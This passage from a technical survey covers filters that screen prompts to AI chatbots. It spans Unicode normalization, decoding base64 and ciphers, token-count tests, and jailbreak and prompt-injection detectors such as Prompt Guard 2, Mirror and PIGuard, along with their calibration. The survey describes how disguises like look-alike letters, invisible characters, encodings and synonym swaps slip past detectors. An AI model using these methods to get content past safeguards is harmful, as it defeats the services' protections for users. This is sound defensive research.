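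Invisible characters have legitimate uses too. In Persian, the same sequence of letters can mean "names of" or "a letter", depending on whether it contains an invisible character that keeps two letters from joining. The Sinhala spelling of "Sri Lanka" needs an invisible joiner to display correctly. Many emoji also depend on joiners, such as the astronaut, which is a person joined to a rocket. A filter that flags every zero-width character will flag a lot of ordinary Persian text and many harmless emoji. The Unicode standard describes when a joiner affects how letters appear, and a filter could use these rules to ignore normal uses.

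A service can keep the raw text and compare it with the normalized version for signs of disguise. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) recommends raising an alert if normalization has removed control or formatting characters. It also recommends testing whether the filter and the model it protects handle Unicode the same way. If the filter removes invisible characters but the model receives the raw text, the model may act on content the filter never checked.

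### Models that read characters

A classifier can also read individual characters, so adding spaces or replacing one letter changes part of its input but leaves the other letters in order. Corll's linear detector works similarly, scoring short runs of characters.

Kushnerov, Shevchuk and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Benchmarking of Deep Learning Architectures for Detecting Adversarial Attacks*, compared eight small networks on 39,234 prompts, half of them malicious. Six networks read words and two read characters. The researchers measured robustness as

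ρ = F1 on disguised text / F1 on clean text

so a value of 1 means that the disguise had no effect. With a space between every letter, ρ was 0.61 for a word-level transformer and 1.00 for a character-level bidirectional LSTM. With look-alikes, the same LSTM had a ρ of 0.98, compared with 0.22 for a word-level convolutional network and 0.02 for a deeper one. On clean prompts the character-level LSTM was almost as accurate as the best word-level model (96.0% against 96.8%), although it had only about 22,000 parameters.

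The comparison is weak evidence about pretrained transformers such as BERT, because the transformer in this study learned its word vectors from scratch on about 27,000 prompts. *Adversarial Robustness in Smishing Detection* (2026), a study of scam text messages, found that pretrained transformers held up better than simpler models, including a combined convolutional and LSTM network, when attackers altered characters. The two transformers scored at most 0.054 on the study's measure of degradation under light and moderate changes, and 0.15 and 0.23 under heavy ones. The two studies are compatible if robustness depends more on how a model splits text and how much language it has learned from than on whether it is an LSTM or a transformer. A transformer can also read characters, as does the 102-million-parameter toxicity detector described in *A New Generation of Perspective API* (2022).

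Character-level reading has drawbacks. On a set of prompts with complex malicious meanings, the character-level LSTM's accuracy was 61.2%, compared with 94.7% for the best word-level network. It wrongly flagged about 1% of ordinary questions from Quora, while the word-level transformer flagged 0.4%. It took 0.78 milliseconds per prompt, compared with 0.04 for the word-level convolutional network, though either is fast enough for most services. On 1,500 heavily disguised prompts, its accuracy was higher than the word-level LSTM's 21.2%, but still only 54.7%. Kushnerov and colleagues did not test base64 or ciphers, which do not preserve familiar sequences of letters.

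Altered spelling is hard to repair with fixed rules. A rule that turns "h3llo" into "hello" by replacing 3 with "e" would also turn "3 apples" into "e apples". *Towards Robust Toxic Content Classification* (2019) instead trained a network to restore altered words from their context. Context is necessary because a word like "duck" can be a disguised swear word or a bird. A simpler option is to include disguised text in the training data. In *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity* (2025), classifiers trained on a mixture of plain and disguised toxic text generally did better than those trained on either alone. Both methods require developers to know roughly which alterations to expect.

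### Decoding and rescanning

A filter can handle a known code by finding strings that fit it, decoding them and running the classifier again. Base64, for example, uses letters, digits, "+" and "/" in groups of four characters, with "=" to fill any gap at the end. The string "aGVsbG8gd29ybGQ=" fits this pattern and decodes to "hello world", which the classifier can score along with the original text.

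A string can be valid base64 without being encoded text. "Sunshine" is valid because it has eight letters, but it decodes to six bytes that aren't readable text. The filter therefore has to check each result and ignore those that make no sense. If a result still looks encoded, the filter decodes it again, because a writer can apply one encoding on top of another.

This loop needs a limit, because otherwise someone could slow the service down by sending deeply nested text. With five decoders and three layers, a filter that tries every combination makes up to 5 + 25 + 125 = 155 attempts on each suspicious string. The filter should also limit the size of its output, since a short compressed string can expand into an enormous one. When it reaches either limit, it can treat the text as unreadable.

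*Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026), which describes an input scanner for AI agents that make payments, recommends adding decoders for base64 and URL encoding. The researchers had not tested nested encodings. On 50 harmless texts written to stress the scanner, its false alarms came from Hebrew policy text, code blocks with payment words and tutorials with numbered steps. Decoding would not fix these errors, because they came from the scanner's rules for readable text.

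### Entropy, token counts and perplexity

A filter can also look for signs of encoding without knowing the code. One is entropy, a measure of how varied the characters in a string are. If p_i is the share of characters that are of type i, the entropy is

H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i

measured in bits per character. "Hello world", in lower case, has an entropy of about 2.85 bits. Its base64 version has about 3.58, because it mixes capitals, small letters and digits and repeats fewer of them.

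Entropy doesn't detect simple ciphers. Shifting every letter three places in the alphabet turns "hello world" into "khoor zruog", which has the same entropy because the shift only renames each letter. Reversing the text doesn't change its entropy either. Hashes, the fixed-length fingerprints that software uses to identify files, are also hard to separate from normal writing. They are usually written with only 16 different symbols, so their entropy can't exceed 4 bits per character, about the level of a long English text. A threshold low enough to catch them would also flag normal writing, and even one that spares normal writing could flag legitimate base64, such as an image embedded in a web page.

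Counting tokens works better against ciphers. *Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025) divides the number of characters in a text by the number of tokens and flags any text with a ratio below 2.92. A 613-character English passage takes 128 tokens with GPT-4o's tokenizer, or 4.8 characters per token. When each letter is shifted three places in the alphabet, the passage takes 294 tokens, or 2.1 characters per token, because the tokenizer has no entries for the scrambled words.

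The researchers tested the method on about 120,000 texts, made by encoding some 20,000 English prompts in five ways. With GPT-4o's tokenizer, the filter was 99.6% accurate on base64, shifted letters, binary and letters replaced by digits, and 99.4% accurate on reversed text. The identical accuracy on four different codes suggests that the filter caught practically all of those texts and that its errors were ordinary prompts flagged by mistake. If so, it flagged about 0.8% of ordinary prompts. The rate could be higher for services that receive a lot of source code or long identifiers, which the tokenizer also splits into short tokens.

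Zychlinski and Kainan handle partly encoded text by sliding a window of a few tokens along the prompt and checking each part separately. This finds short encoded passages, but a single hash or unusual surname may be enough to trigger an alarm.

Chinese and Arabic are a larger problem, because their normal ratio of characters to tokens overlaps with that of encoded English. The researchers therefore use a second tokenizer, from the older GPT-2, to recognize these scripts so that the filter can exempt them from the test. GPT-2's tokenizer often needs more than one token per Chinese character. For example, it uses six tokens for the three characters of "你好吗" ("how are you?"). The researchers did not study coded text in those languages, and the exemption might let it through.

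Perplexity is a related but more expensive measure of how badly a language model predicts a text. For N tokens it is

PPL = exp(−(1/N) Σ log P(token i | earlier tokens))

If a language model gives every token a probability of one in ten, the perplexity is 10. Scrambled text tends to score higher because the model gives its tokens lower probabilities. In tests with three small language models, Zychlinski and Kainan found that perplexity alone did not clearly separate ordinary prompts from encoded ones, but perplexity combined with characters per token did. One likely reason perplexity alone fell short is that some codes are repetitive. Binary text consists of zeros, ones and spaces, so a model can predict much of it after the first few symbols. Perplexity also requires running a language model on every prompt, whereas counting tokens adds almost no computation if the service already tokenizes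 the text.

### When the code is unknown

A list of decoders can never be complete, because anyone can invent another code. Substituting the letters of the English alphabet for one another allows about 4 × 10²⁶ arrangements, and a writer can combine such a cipher with reversed text, base64 or a drawing. A writer can also explain a new code in the prompt before using it, so the language model may decode a message for which the filter has no decoder.

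A service can refuse any message it can't decode, or ask the user to rewrite it in plain language. The characters-per-token results support this approach, since one threshold caught five different codes without decoding any of them. The approach would also suit a bank's customer service chatbot, whose users have little reason to send encoded text.

The policy is much harder to apply in a programming assistant. Its users paste source code, hashes and error logs, and often have harmless reasons to ask what a base64 string contains. Refusing unreadable input would block much of that work. The service could instead decode what it recognizes and send only the rest to a slower check. A multilingual service also has to avoid treating text as unreadable just because its filter handles the language badly.

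Refusing text flagged as encoded also can't stop disguises made of ordinary words. The first letters of "Have every little lion observe" spell "hello", but the sentence contains only common English words, so a test for encoded text is unlikely to flag it. Normalization can't recover the original words when they have been replaced with synonyms. When Shill and Nandi replaced about a fifth of the words in machine-written texts with synonyms, the share that one detector caught fell from 74% to 30%.

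## Jailbreaks and prompt injections

Many jailbreaks and prompt injections use ordinary language, so decoding and normalization don't expose them. A detector has to recognize that the writer is trying to change how the model behaves, which is a separate task from recognizing harmful requests.

### Manipulation and harmful content

Meta's documentation for *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*, a widely used detector, distinguishes jailbreaks from prompt injections by method. Jailbreaks try to override the safety features built into a model, while prompt injections work through untrusted material in the model's input. A plain harmful request, such as asking a chatbot for a hateful post, uses neither method.

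| | Direct wording | Manipulative wording |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless content | "How do I bake bread?" | The bread question inside a template that tells the model to drop its rules |
| Harmful content | A plain request for a hateful post | The request for a hateful post inside the same template |

A content filter should flag the bottom row, and a manipulation detector should flag the right-hand column.

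A harmless question inside a jailbreak template belongs in the top right. Meta's detector should still flag the prompt, because Meta's labels depend only on whether a prompt tries to override instructions, not on whether it is harmful or likely to work. A service that only needs to block harmful answers could let it through.

A quoted attack belongs in the top left if the writer only wants to discuss it. For example, a teacher might paste in a jailbreak and ask which tactics it uses. The prompt then contains every word of the attack, much as counter-speech contains the insult it responds to.

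Role-play can fall into any of the four cells. "Pretend you are a pirate and explain the tides" is direct and harmless. A request to play a computer without rules is manipulative, whatever question follows. A novelist's request for a villain's speech is direct, and whether it is harmful depends on what the speech has to contain.

Injections are harder to classify because the same sentence can be a normal instruction or an injection depending on who wrote it. "Recommend the Grand Hotel" is a normal instruction from the travel agency that runs a chatbot, but an injection if the hotel hides it in its web page. A detector that receives only the sentence can't distinguish the two cases. The first Prompt Guard, described in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), had separate labels for jailbreaks and for instructions embedded in third-party material. Meta dropped the second label in the current version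 because it found the category too broad to be useful.

Confusing harmful requests with attempts to manipulate a model can make a detector look worse than it is. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tested an injection detector from ProtectAI, which caught none of the plain harmful requests. That is the right result for a detector of manipulation, but it should have caught the injections hidden in third-party material, and it caught only 8% of them. Corll at first believed that his own detector and Prompt Guard 2 had both failed on a set of rephrased attacks, since each caught only about 21%, but the set turned out to be direct harmful requests. Training data contain the same confusion. Of 167 examples that Corll removed from his collection after review, 34.1% were harmful content mislabeled as prompt injection.

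Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) use "jailbreak" more loosely still in *Detecting Jailbreak Attempts in Clinical Training LLMs Through Automated Linguistic Feature Extraction*, a study of medical students who practice on simulated patients. They counted a message as a jailbreak if it became unprofessional, irrelevant or unethical as the student steered the model off task. Fine-tuned encoders rated each message on four such qualities, and a random forest used the ratings to detect jailbreaks, with an F1 of 0.78 on 281 messages. This result is hardly comparable with those of the detectors below.

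### Tree models over embeddings

In 2024, two teams trained tree models on embeddings of prompts. Ayub and Majumdar (2024), in *Embedding-based classifiers can detect prompt injection attacks*, collected 467,057 prompts, 23.5% of them malicious. When they projected the embeddings onto two dimensions, attacks and harmless prompts overlapped. A random forest had the highest AUC, 0.764, compared with 0.637 for logistic regression on the same embeddings. Four published detectors had AUCs between 0.500 and 0.594.

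The F1 scores in that study are misleading. The random forest had an F1 of 0.868, but a detector from the company deepset had 0.860 even though its AUC was 0.500, no better than guessing. The scores for the published detectors were probably calculated with harmless prompts as the target category, in which case a program that called every prompt harmless would have an F1 of about 0.87. The random forest's figures look like averages over both categories. If they are, and if the AUC comes from yes-or-no decisions, the forest caught about 56% of the attacks and wrongly flagged about 4% of the harmless prompts.

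In *Improved Large Language Model Jailbreak Detection via Pretrained Embeddings*, Galinkin and Sablotny (2024) also tried a simpler method that gives a new prompt the label of its nearest neighbor among the stored embeddings of known prompts. This method had an F1 of 0.79 on their held-out data, compared with 0.83 for their best random forest. On JailbreakHub, a collection of jailbreaks that people had shared online, the random forest scored 0.960 and the first Prompt Guard scored 0.303.

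The JailbreakHub result probably reflects memorization. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) assembled JailbreakHub from Reddit, Discord and other sites for *Do Anything Now* and found 1,405 jailbreaks in it. Galinkin and Sablotny's training data came from the same researchers and also contained 1,405 jailbreaks. On ToxicChat, a separate set of chatbot prompts, the forest missed 81% of the jailbreaks and had an F1 of 0.283, compared with 0.529 for Prompt Guard.

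Such detectors are still used as a low-compute option. *Send a SCOUT First* (2026), which chooses among several detectors for each request, includes seven classifiers that share one embedding and take about 10 milliseconds.

### Prompt Guard 2

Prompt Guard 2 is a fine-tuned encoder that labels text as benign or malicious. It comes in versions with 86 million and 22 million parameters. Meta trained both on public collections of attacks and harmless text, attacks it had generated, and data from attempts to break earlier versions. Meta also modified the tokenizer to resist attacks that insert spaces or split words.

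The main change from the first version is in the training objective. An encoder with two raw outputs, f₁ for benign and f₂ for malicious, has an "energy" of

E = −log(e^f₁ + e^f₂)

Outputs of 1 and −1 give an energy of about −1.1 and a probability of 88% that the text is benign. Outputs of 6 and −6 give an energy of about −6 and a probability above 99.999%. Meta added a penalty for strongly negative energies on benign training prompts, which discourages the model from fitting those prompts too closely. Meta credits the penalty with reserving the highest scores for texts that resemble known attacks, even on unfamiliar data.

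On Meta's own test, recall at a 1% false positive rate rose from 21.2% for the first version to 97.5% for the larger new model and 88.7% for the smaller one. The AUC rose only slightly, from 0.987 to 0.998 and 0.995. Meta built the test from datasets it had not used for training, but the test is private, so outsiders can't repeat it.

Results elsewhere vary widely. Mozilla.ai's documentation page *Prompt Guard 2* reports that Meta's detector had a recall of 97.3% on prompts from Gandalf, a game in which players try to trick a chatbot into revealing a password, but an F1 of only 0.235 on deepset's collection of injections. One possible reason is that the detector looks for explicit, known attack patterns, while collections of injections often include subtler attacks.

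Both models read at most 512 tokens at a time. The jailbreaks that Shen and colleagues collected averaged 555 tokens, so many of them would not fit. Meta advises splitting long texts into segments and scanning them in parallel, but each segment adds another chance of a false alarm. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless segments, and its errors are independent, it will flag nearly 10% of harmless documents with ten segments.

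### Mirror

Corll began Mirror in response to Ayub and Majumdar, to find out whether injections are inherently hard to separate with a simple classifier or whether the embeddings and data were at fault. Public collections mix languages, lengths, topics and formats unevenly. Shen and colleagues, for example, found that jailbreaks were on average 1.5 times as long as regular prompts. A classifier trained on such data can score well by flagging long prompts.

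Mirror is a method of choosing training examples that removes these shortcuts. Corll divides the data into 32 cells, one for each combination of eight kinds of attack and four languages (English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic). The attacks include overriding instructions, role-play, extracting hidden information and injections in third-party material. Each cell also holds harmless texts that match its attacks in format, topic and approximate length. If a cell contains attacks written as Russian emails, it needs harmless Russian emails too. The texts are matched as groups, so an attack doesn't need its own harmless rewrite.

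The final collection has 5,000 examples. Corll filled 31 of the 32 cells but found almost no usable examples for the remaining one, Russian attempts to get around a model's constraints. Most English cells have 234 attacks and 199 harmless texts, while cells in other languages have at most 41 attacks. He left plain harmful requests out of the attacks.

The classifier is the linear SVM on character n-grams described earlier. It records only whether an n-gram occurs, not how often, and ignores any that appears in fewer than five training texts. Corll built the 524-text test set himself, from the same kinds of public sources as the training data. He set it aside before training and used content hashes to check that no text appeared in both sets. In an earlier round without this precaution, 18.6% of the evaluation texts also appeared in the unmatched training data.

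| | Mirror's linear model | Prompt Guard 2 (22M) |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 92.07% | 59.14% |
| Precision | 88.5% | 88.7% |
| Recall | 96.0% | 44.4% |
| False positive rate, ordinary test | 11.2% | 5.1% |
| False positive rate, security documents | 51.9% | 21.3% |

The gap in F1 is too large to be due to chance, but the test conditions favor Mirror. Its training and test data cover the same attacks and languages, while Prompt Guard 2 ran untuned at its default threshold. Corll's eight categories are also broader than Meta's definition, which requires an explicit attempt to override instructions. Of the four languages in the test, Meta reports evaluating the detector only in English. The larger Prompt Guard 2 has multilingual pretraining, but its recall was nearly the same as the smaller one's, so multilingual pretraining alone did not close the gap.

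The last row of the table comes from a harder test, made up of harmless texts that quote or discuss attacks, such as security white papers and write-ups of hacking exercises. Mirror's model flagged more than half of them at a threshold of 0 and still flagged 12.3% at a threshold of 2. Corll concludes that neither model can reliably tell an attack from a discussion of one.

### Explaining a flag

*A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (Islam and Surdeanu, 2026) presents a detector that flags unsafe prompts and marks the words that caused the flag, which a blocked user or a moderator may want to know. One encoder feeds two small output layers, one that labels the whole prompt safe or unsafe and one that labels each word. The detector comes in three sizes, with 22, 86 and 304 million parameters.

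Existing datasets don't mark which words make a prompt unsafe, so the researchers had GPT-4o-mini mark them. Because LLMs tend to go along with the assumptions in a question, the researchers tested the model by asking why a prompt was safe and, separately, why the same prompt was unsafe. If it rejected the false assumption and accepted the true one, they kept the words that appeared in both answers. Otherwise they trained on the prompt's label alone.

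Training also gives extra weight to mistakes on words with a strong association. For a word that occurs c_s times in safe contexts and c_u times in unsafe ones, the association is

δ = |c_s − c_u| / (c_s + c_u)

(leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero). The detector sets δ to 0 if the word's label in the current prompt goes against its usual one. The normal training loss is then multiplied by

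1 + δ(1 − p)^γ

where p is the probability that the detector gave the correct label and γ controls how quickly the extra weight fades as p rises. If "kill" is unsafe in 90 of 100 training examples, δ is 0.8. With γ = 2 and p = 0.2, a mistake on an unsafe use counts about 1.5 times as much as normal. In "How to kill a computer process?" the word is safe, so δ is 0 and the loss doesn't change. The benefit is modest. The full method beat ordinary training in 22 of 36 comparisons.

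Islam and Surdeanu tested whether the marked words drive the decision by hiding them and running the detector again. On one dataset, the largest model's F1 fell from 87.8% to 66.1% with the top word hidden and to 37.8% with the top three hidden, so the explanations reflect what the detector uses. They can't show that the detector is right to use those words, but a reviewer who sees "kill" marked in a question about computers will know why the detector raised a false alarm.

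This detector belongs in the bottom row of the two-by-two table, since its three datasets label prompts as unsafe whether or not they are manipulative. Islam and Surdeanu present the detector's large lead over Prompt Guard 2 as a sign of robustness. The larger Prompt Guard 2 model had an F1 of only 8.5% on one dataset, but it is designed to detect manipulation, not the harmful content that the dataset labels.

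### Over-blocking

Words like "ignore" are common in both attack collections and harmless requests. A detector can learn to flag the word itself, so that it blocks a programmer who asks whether to ignore a warning. Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, built a test called NotInject to measure this over-blocking. They looked for words that ranked much higher by frequency in attacks than in harmless prompts. GPT-4o-mini and three people with security expertise narrowed the list to 113 trigger words. GPT-4o-mini then wrote 339 harmless sentences: 113 with one trigger word, 113 with two and 113 with three. The researchers checked the sentences by hand.

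They also trained a detector, which they later renamed PIGuard and published in *PIGuard* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The table gives results from the 2024 version.

| Detector | NotInject sentences passed | Other harmless prompts passed | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard (first version) | 0.9% | 26.8% | 97.1% |
| deepset | 5.3% | 34.1% | 91.5% |
| ProtectAI, version 2 | 56.6% | 86.2% | 48.6% |
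| Lakera Guard | 87.6% | 90.9% | 53.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 99.7% | 95.2% | 28.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.7% | 90.8% | 79.1% |
| PIGuard | 87.3% | 85.7% | 77.4% |

Llama Guard 3, an LLM trained mainly to detect harmful content, scores 99.7% on NotInject partly because it flags few inputs of any kind, since it also misses most of the attacks.

PIGuard's remedy uses the detector to find its own trigger words. After a first round of training, the researchers ran the detector on every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token can't be an attack, so any token it flagged revealed a bias. GPT-4o-mini then wrote 1,000 harmless texts from random combinations of the flagged tokens, and the researchers added these texts to the training data and retrained the detector from scratch.

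Adding 435 examples of attacks in formats such as emails and spreadsheets to the basic training data raised the share of attacks caught from 70.2% to 76.0%, but cut the pass rate on NotInject from 75.2% to 64.3%. Retraining from scratch with the new harmless texts included then raised the pass rate to 87.3% without reducing detection. Fine-tuning the existing detector on the same texts reached only 68.1%.

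Part of the gain probably comes from the similarity between the remedy and the test. For both, GPT-4o-mini wrote sentences using one, two or three words from lists of trigger words. On other harmless prompts, the remedy raised the pass rate only from 81.4% to 85.7%. PIGuard still flagged about one in seven of them, which is far too many for a service that blocks every flagged prompt.

More recent detectors do better on NotInject. Mozilla.ai's page gives a false positive rate of 3.2% for Prompt Guard 2, apparently on a subset of the sentences. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) tested several LLM-based detectors and found that the false positive rate of some still depended on the number of trigger words. The rate for IBM's Granite model rose from 1.8% with one trigger word to 10.6% with three.

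A classifier that does well on NotInject may still over-block. The smaller Prompt Guard 2 flagged 21.3% of Corll's security documents, which contain whole quoted attacks instead of single suspicious words. Li and Liu themselves warn that NotInject may understate the problem in specialized fields such as medicine and finance. Kholkar and Ahuja (2025) generated context-specific training data in *CAPTURE* and report far fewer misses and false alarms on their own tests. But Shire and Kim, reviewing this work in 2026, knew of no method that had eliminated over-blocking on harmless security-related prompts from outside sources.

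### Data design and model size

Corll argues that for a first screen, "strict data geometry can matter more than model scale". This argument holds only if badly designed data causes errors and better data reduces errors by more than a bigger model would.

There is good evidence that detectors learn accidental features of their data. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) audited a collection in which two thirds of the texts used one of five fixed wrappers, four only for attacks and one only for harmless texts, so a program could label all of these texts correctly from their opening words. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) found that defenses react to an instruction's position, trigger words and unfamiliar topics, and that separate prompt detectors show the same effects. Such shortcuts help explain why detectors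 can score so well on their developers' own tests. According to *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026), ProtectAI and deepset both report nearly perfect accuracy on their own test sets, yet ProtectAI's detector caught under half of the attacks in Li and Liu's test.

Changing the data while keeping the model fixed also clearly affects performance. Corll trained the same linear classifier three times on each of several mixtures of matched and unmatched examples. The average F1 was 0.837 with only matched examples, 0.819 with equal parts and 0.788 with no matched examples. PIGuard and the ProtectAI and deepset detectors use the same encoder architecture at the same size, but their pass rates on NotInject range from 5% to 87%. Corll's other main piece of evidence is weaker. F1 rose from 0.835 to 0.918 when he reorganized and cleaned his data, but the test set changed between measurements.

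The argument is weakest in its comparison with model size. Mirror's model and Prompt Guard 2 differ in size, training data, definition of an attack and how they process text, so Corll's head-to-head result can't isolate the effect of any one of these. Islam and Surdeanu did vary size and data separately, though for harmful content rather than manipulation. When they tested detectors on datasets other than the training set, going from 22 million to 304 million parameters raised F1 by 3 to 14 points in five of six comparisons and made no difference in the sixth. For the largest model, choosing the better of two training sets raised F1 by 4 to 12 points, about as much as increasing model size did.

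Contrary to Corll's main result, the larger model raised fewer than half as many false alarms as the smaller one on his security documents. Thresholds may explain some of that difference, because Prompt Guard 2 flagged less of everything. A fairer experiment would train a linear model and an encoder on matched data and another pair on unmatched data, set all four models to the same false positive rate, and test them on attacks and quoted attacks collected by someone else.

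## Combining the detectors into one system

A service that screens for hate speech, bias, deception and manipulation usually needs several detectors and a rule that turns their scores into one action. That rule can double the false alarms or let through content that one of the detectors caught.

### One message from start to finish

Suppose a user asks a cooking chatbot, "Can I ignore the wаrning light on my oven?" The "a" in "warning" is Cyrillic because the user switches between two keyboards. The system keeps the original message, makes a normalized copy for the detectors and notes that one word mixes scripts. Four detectors score the copy in parallel, so the user waits only for the slowest one, but the service still uses compute for all four. The scores are 0.01 for hate, 0.02 for stereotypes, 0.10 for deception and 0.80 for manipulation. The manipulation score is high because "ignore"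 is common in attacks.

A calibration step lowers the manipulation score to 0.67 because that detector tends to be overconfident. The service allows a message if every score is below 0.3, blocks it if any score is above 0.95, and sends everything else to an LLM judge. The judge classifies this message as a question about an oven, and the chatbot answers it. A service could also send doubtful messages to a human reviewer, but few chatbot users would wait for the review.

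The detectors depend on the cleaning step. In tests by Ahmed and colleagues, their system caught all 100 harmful base64 prompts when it decoded them first, but only 7% without decoding.

The right action also depends on which detector fired. *JurEE Not Judges* (Nasrabadi, 2024) describes an early system for bank chatbots whose labels include "vulnerable", for customers who mention self-harm or domestic violence, and "complaint". Blocking those messages would be a poor response, and a bank would presumably want its staff to read them. A system that passes on only its highest score, without the label, can't distinguish these messages from ones that should be blocked.

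### Calibrating the scores

If a detector is well calibrated, about 70% of the texts that score 0.7 are harmful. Separately trained detectors rarely share such a scale, and even Shire and Kim's identically trained encoders didn't. When a system averages raw scores, an overconfident detector has too much influence.

A common measure of the problem is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts N verdicts into groups by confidence, meaning the probability that the detector gives its own verdict, and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

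ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) |acc(b) − conf(b)|

Here n_b is the number of verdicts in group b. Suppose a detector gives 60 verdicts with 95% confidence and gets 57 right, then gives 40 with 80% confidence and gets 28 right. Its accuracy matches its confidence in the first group and is 10 points lower in the second, so the ECE is 0.4 × 10, or 4 points.

Temperature scaling is a simple correction. It divides the raw score s by a constant T before applying the logistic function:

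p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s/T))

Developers choose the T that best fits labeled texts the detector has not trained on. Values above 1 pull every score toward 0.5. For example, T = 2 turns 0.80 into 0.67, and T = 6 turns 0.99 into 0.68. In *Safety-Flag* (2026), four open LLMs used as moderators needed temperatures between 5.7 and 8.1, so their raw scores were far too extreme. The correction cut their ECE on held-out texts from 12.5–19.8% to 3.5–5.1%.

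*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) found that temperature scaling helped more with chatbots' answers, but contextual calibration was more effective for prompts. Contextual calibration measures which verdict a model favors when its input has no content, then corrects for that tendency.

Temperature scaling doesn't change the order of a detector's scores, so it can't improve the AUC or separate inputs that the detector scored the same. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) describes an LLM guard that reasons before giving a verdict. Almost all its scores (99.8%) were at 0 or 1, which left no range for adjusting the threshold. At a false positive rate of 1%, it kept only about a tenth of its recall. A guard that gave a label directly had smoother scores, with an ECE of 4.3% before temperature scaling and 1.5% after it.

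A score calibrated on a test set can be far too high in real traffic because harmful texts are rarer there. Suppose half of the test prompts are attacks and a new prompt scores 0.9, which means odds of 9 to 1. If one prompt in a thousand is an attack in real traffic, the odds become 9 × 1/999, and the probability is about 0.9%. This correction assumes that attacks and harmless prompts otherwise resemble those in the test set.

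Different kinds of attack can also need different thresholds. Ahmed and colleagues' system gave an average score of 0.79 to harmful requests with meaningless characters attached, 0.63 to decoded base64 and 0.05 to requests inside a harmless-looking structure. At the default threshold of 0.25, it caught none of the 60 structured prompts. They suggest lowering the threshold to 0.03 when a prompt shows signs of such a structure, like wording about research or education, and report that this catches all 60 with no false alarms.

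That result is doubtful. The paper also gives scores between 0.019 and 0.023 for most of the structured prompts, which would put them below the new threshold. Its claim of no false alarms conflicts with its reported precision. Students and researchers use the same wording for legitimate reasons, so the lower threshold could cause many false alarms for them.

### Five decision rules

Let p_i be the score from detector i and t_i its threshold. F_i and R_i are the detector's false positive rate and recall, and Π denotes a product. The error rates in the table assume that the detectors' mistakes are independent, and the recall column also assumes that all the detectors are meant to detect the same thing.

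| Rule | The system flags a text if | False positive rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | at least one p_i ≥ t_i | 1 − Π(1 − F_i) | 1 − Π(1 − R_i) |
| All | every p_i ≥ t_i | ΠF_i | ΠR_i |
| Average | (1/n)Σp_i ≥ t | needs measuring | needs measuring |
| Learned weighting | b + Σw_i p_i ≥ 0 | needs measuring | needs measuring |
| Two-stage cascade | p_1 ≥ t_1 and then p_2 ≥ t_2 | F_1F_2 | R_1R_2 |

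The "any" rule, which flags a text if at least one detector flags it, is the natural choice when detectors look for different things, because a post can be hateful without containing a jailbreak. But it raises the false alarm rate. Five independent detectors that each flag 1% of harmless texts together flag 1 − 0.99⁵ = 4.9% of them. To keep the total at 1%, each detector would have to flag only about 0.2%.

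Under this rule, a weak detector adds many false positives for the few violations it catches. If a deception detector performs at chance and flags 5% of all content, it catches 5% of the lies and adds nearly 5 percentage points to the system's false positive rate. Since deception detectors have done poorly on unfamiliar topics, a service could reasonably leave general deception out of the rule and screen only for scams.

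Flagging a prompt only when all detectors flag it makes no sense for detectors of different categories, but it can work for two detectors of the same thing. The next table shows the results for two independent manipulation detectors, each with 80% recall and a 1% false positive rate, when one prompt in a thousand is an attack.

| Rule | Recall | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
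| One detector alone | 80% | 1% | 7.4% |
| Any | 96% | 1.99% | 4.6% |
| All | 64% | 0.01% | 86.5% |

*GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) tested the "any" rule on an encoder with 0.3 billion parameters. The encoder labels a prompt as safe or unsafe overall, and also checks it for 14 categories of harm and 11 jailbreak strategies. The table gives F1 scores on three of the paper's five prompt sets and the average for all five.

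| The system flags a prompt if it finds | OpenAI Moderation | SimpleSafetyTests | HarmBench | Average of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An unsafe overall label | 73.0 | 93.4 | 95.8 | 87.0 |
| An unsafe label or a harm category | 69.0 | 97.7 | 99.0 | 87.7 |
| An unsafe label or a jailbreak strategy | 70.3 | 95.6 | 98.5 | 87.2 |
| Any of the three | 66.9 | 98.7 | 99.3 | 87.3 |

The extra checks improved results on SimpleSafetyTests and HarmBench, where most prompts are clearly harmful and additional flags do little damage. They worsened results on OpenAI's set, which has more borderline prompts. Most ordinary traffic is harmless, so a service should probably give more weight to that loss than to the averages. The researchers left the jailbreak check out of their default rule. They chose that default by comparing results on these same benchmarks, so even its 0.7-point gain may be slightly overstated.

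GLiGuard also applies an opposite rule to chatbots' answers. If it identifies an answer as a refusal, it classifies the answer as safe regardless of the other labels. This avoids blocking a polite refusal that mentions the harmful topic, but one mistaken refusal label can let a harmful answer through.

### When detectors make the same mistakes

Two detectors that each miss 20% of attacks miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% together if their misses are independent. If they fail on the same texts, they miss 20% together and the second detector adds nothing. More generally, if both have miss rate m and their misses have correlation ρ, the share that both miss is

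m² + ρm(1 − m)

With m = 0.2 and ρ = 0.5, they miss 12% together.

Overlap between the detectors' false alarms lowers the total under the "any" rule. Five detectors that flag the same 1% of harmless texts flag only 1% together. But the same overlap removes most of the benefit of the "all" rule. If the two manipulation detectors above flagged exactly the same harmless prompts, the precision of "all" would fall from 86.5% to 6%. Some overlap is likely, because several prompt detectors have learned to react to the same trigger words.

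*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) notes that work on safeguards for language models combines them without measuring whether their errors differ. One simple measure is the double-fault rate, the share of texts that two detectors both get wrong. The paper warns that such measures predict a combination's accuracy only imperfectly. Using products from different companies does not guarantee independent errors either. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) cites a finding that when LLMs from different vendors are both wrong, they give the same answer in most cases.

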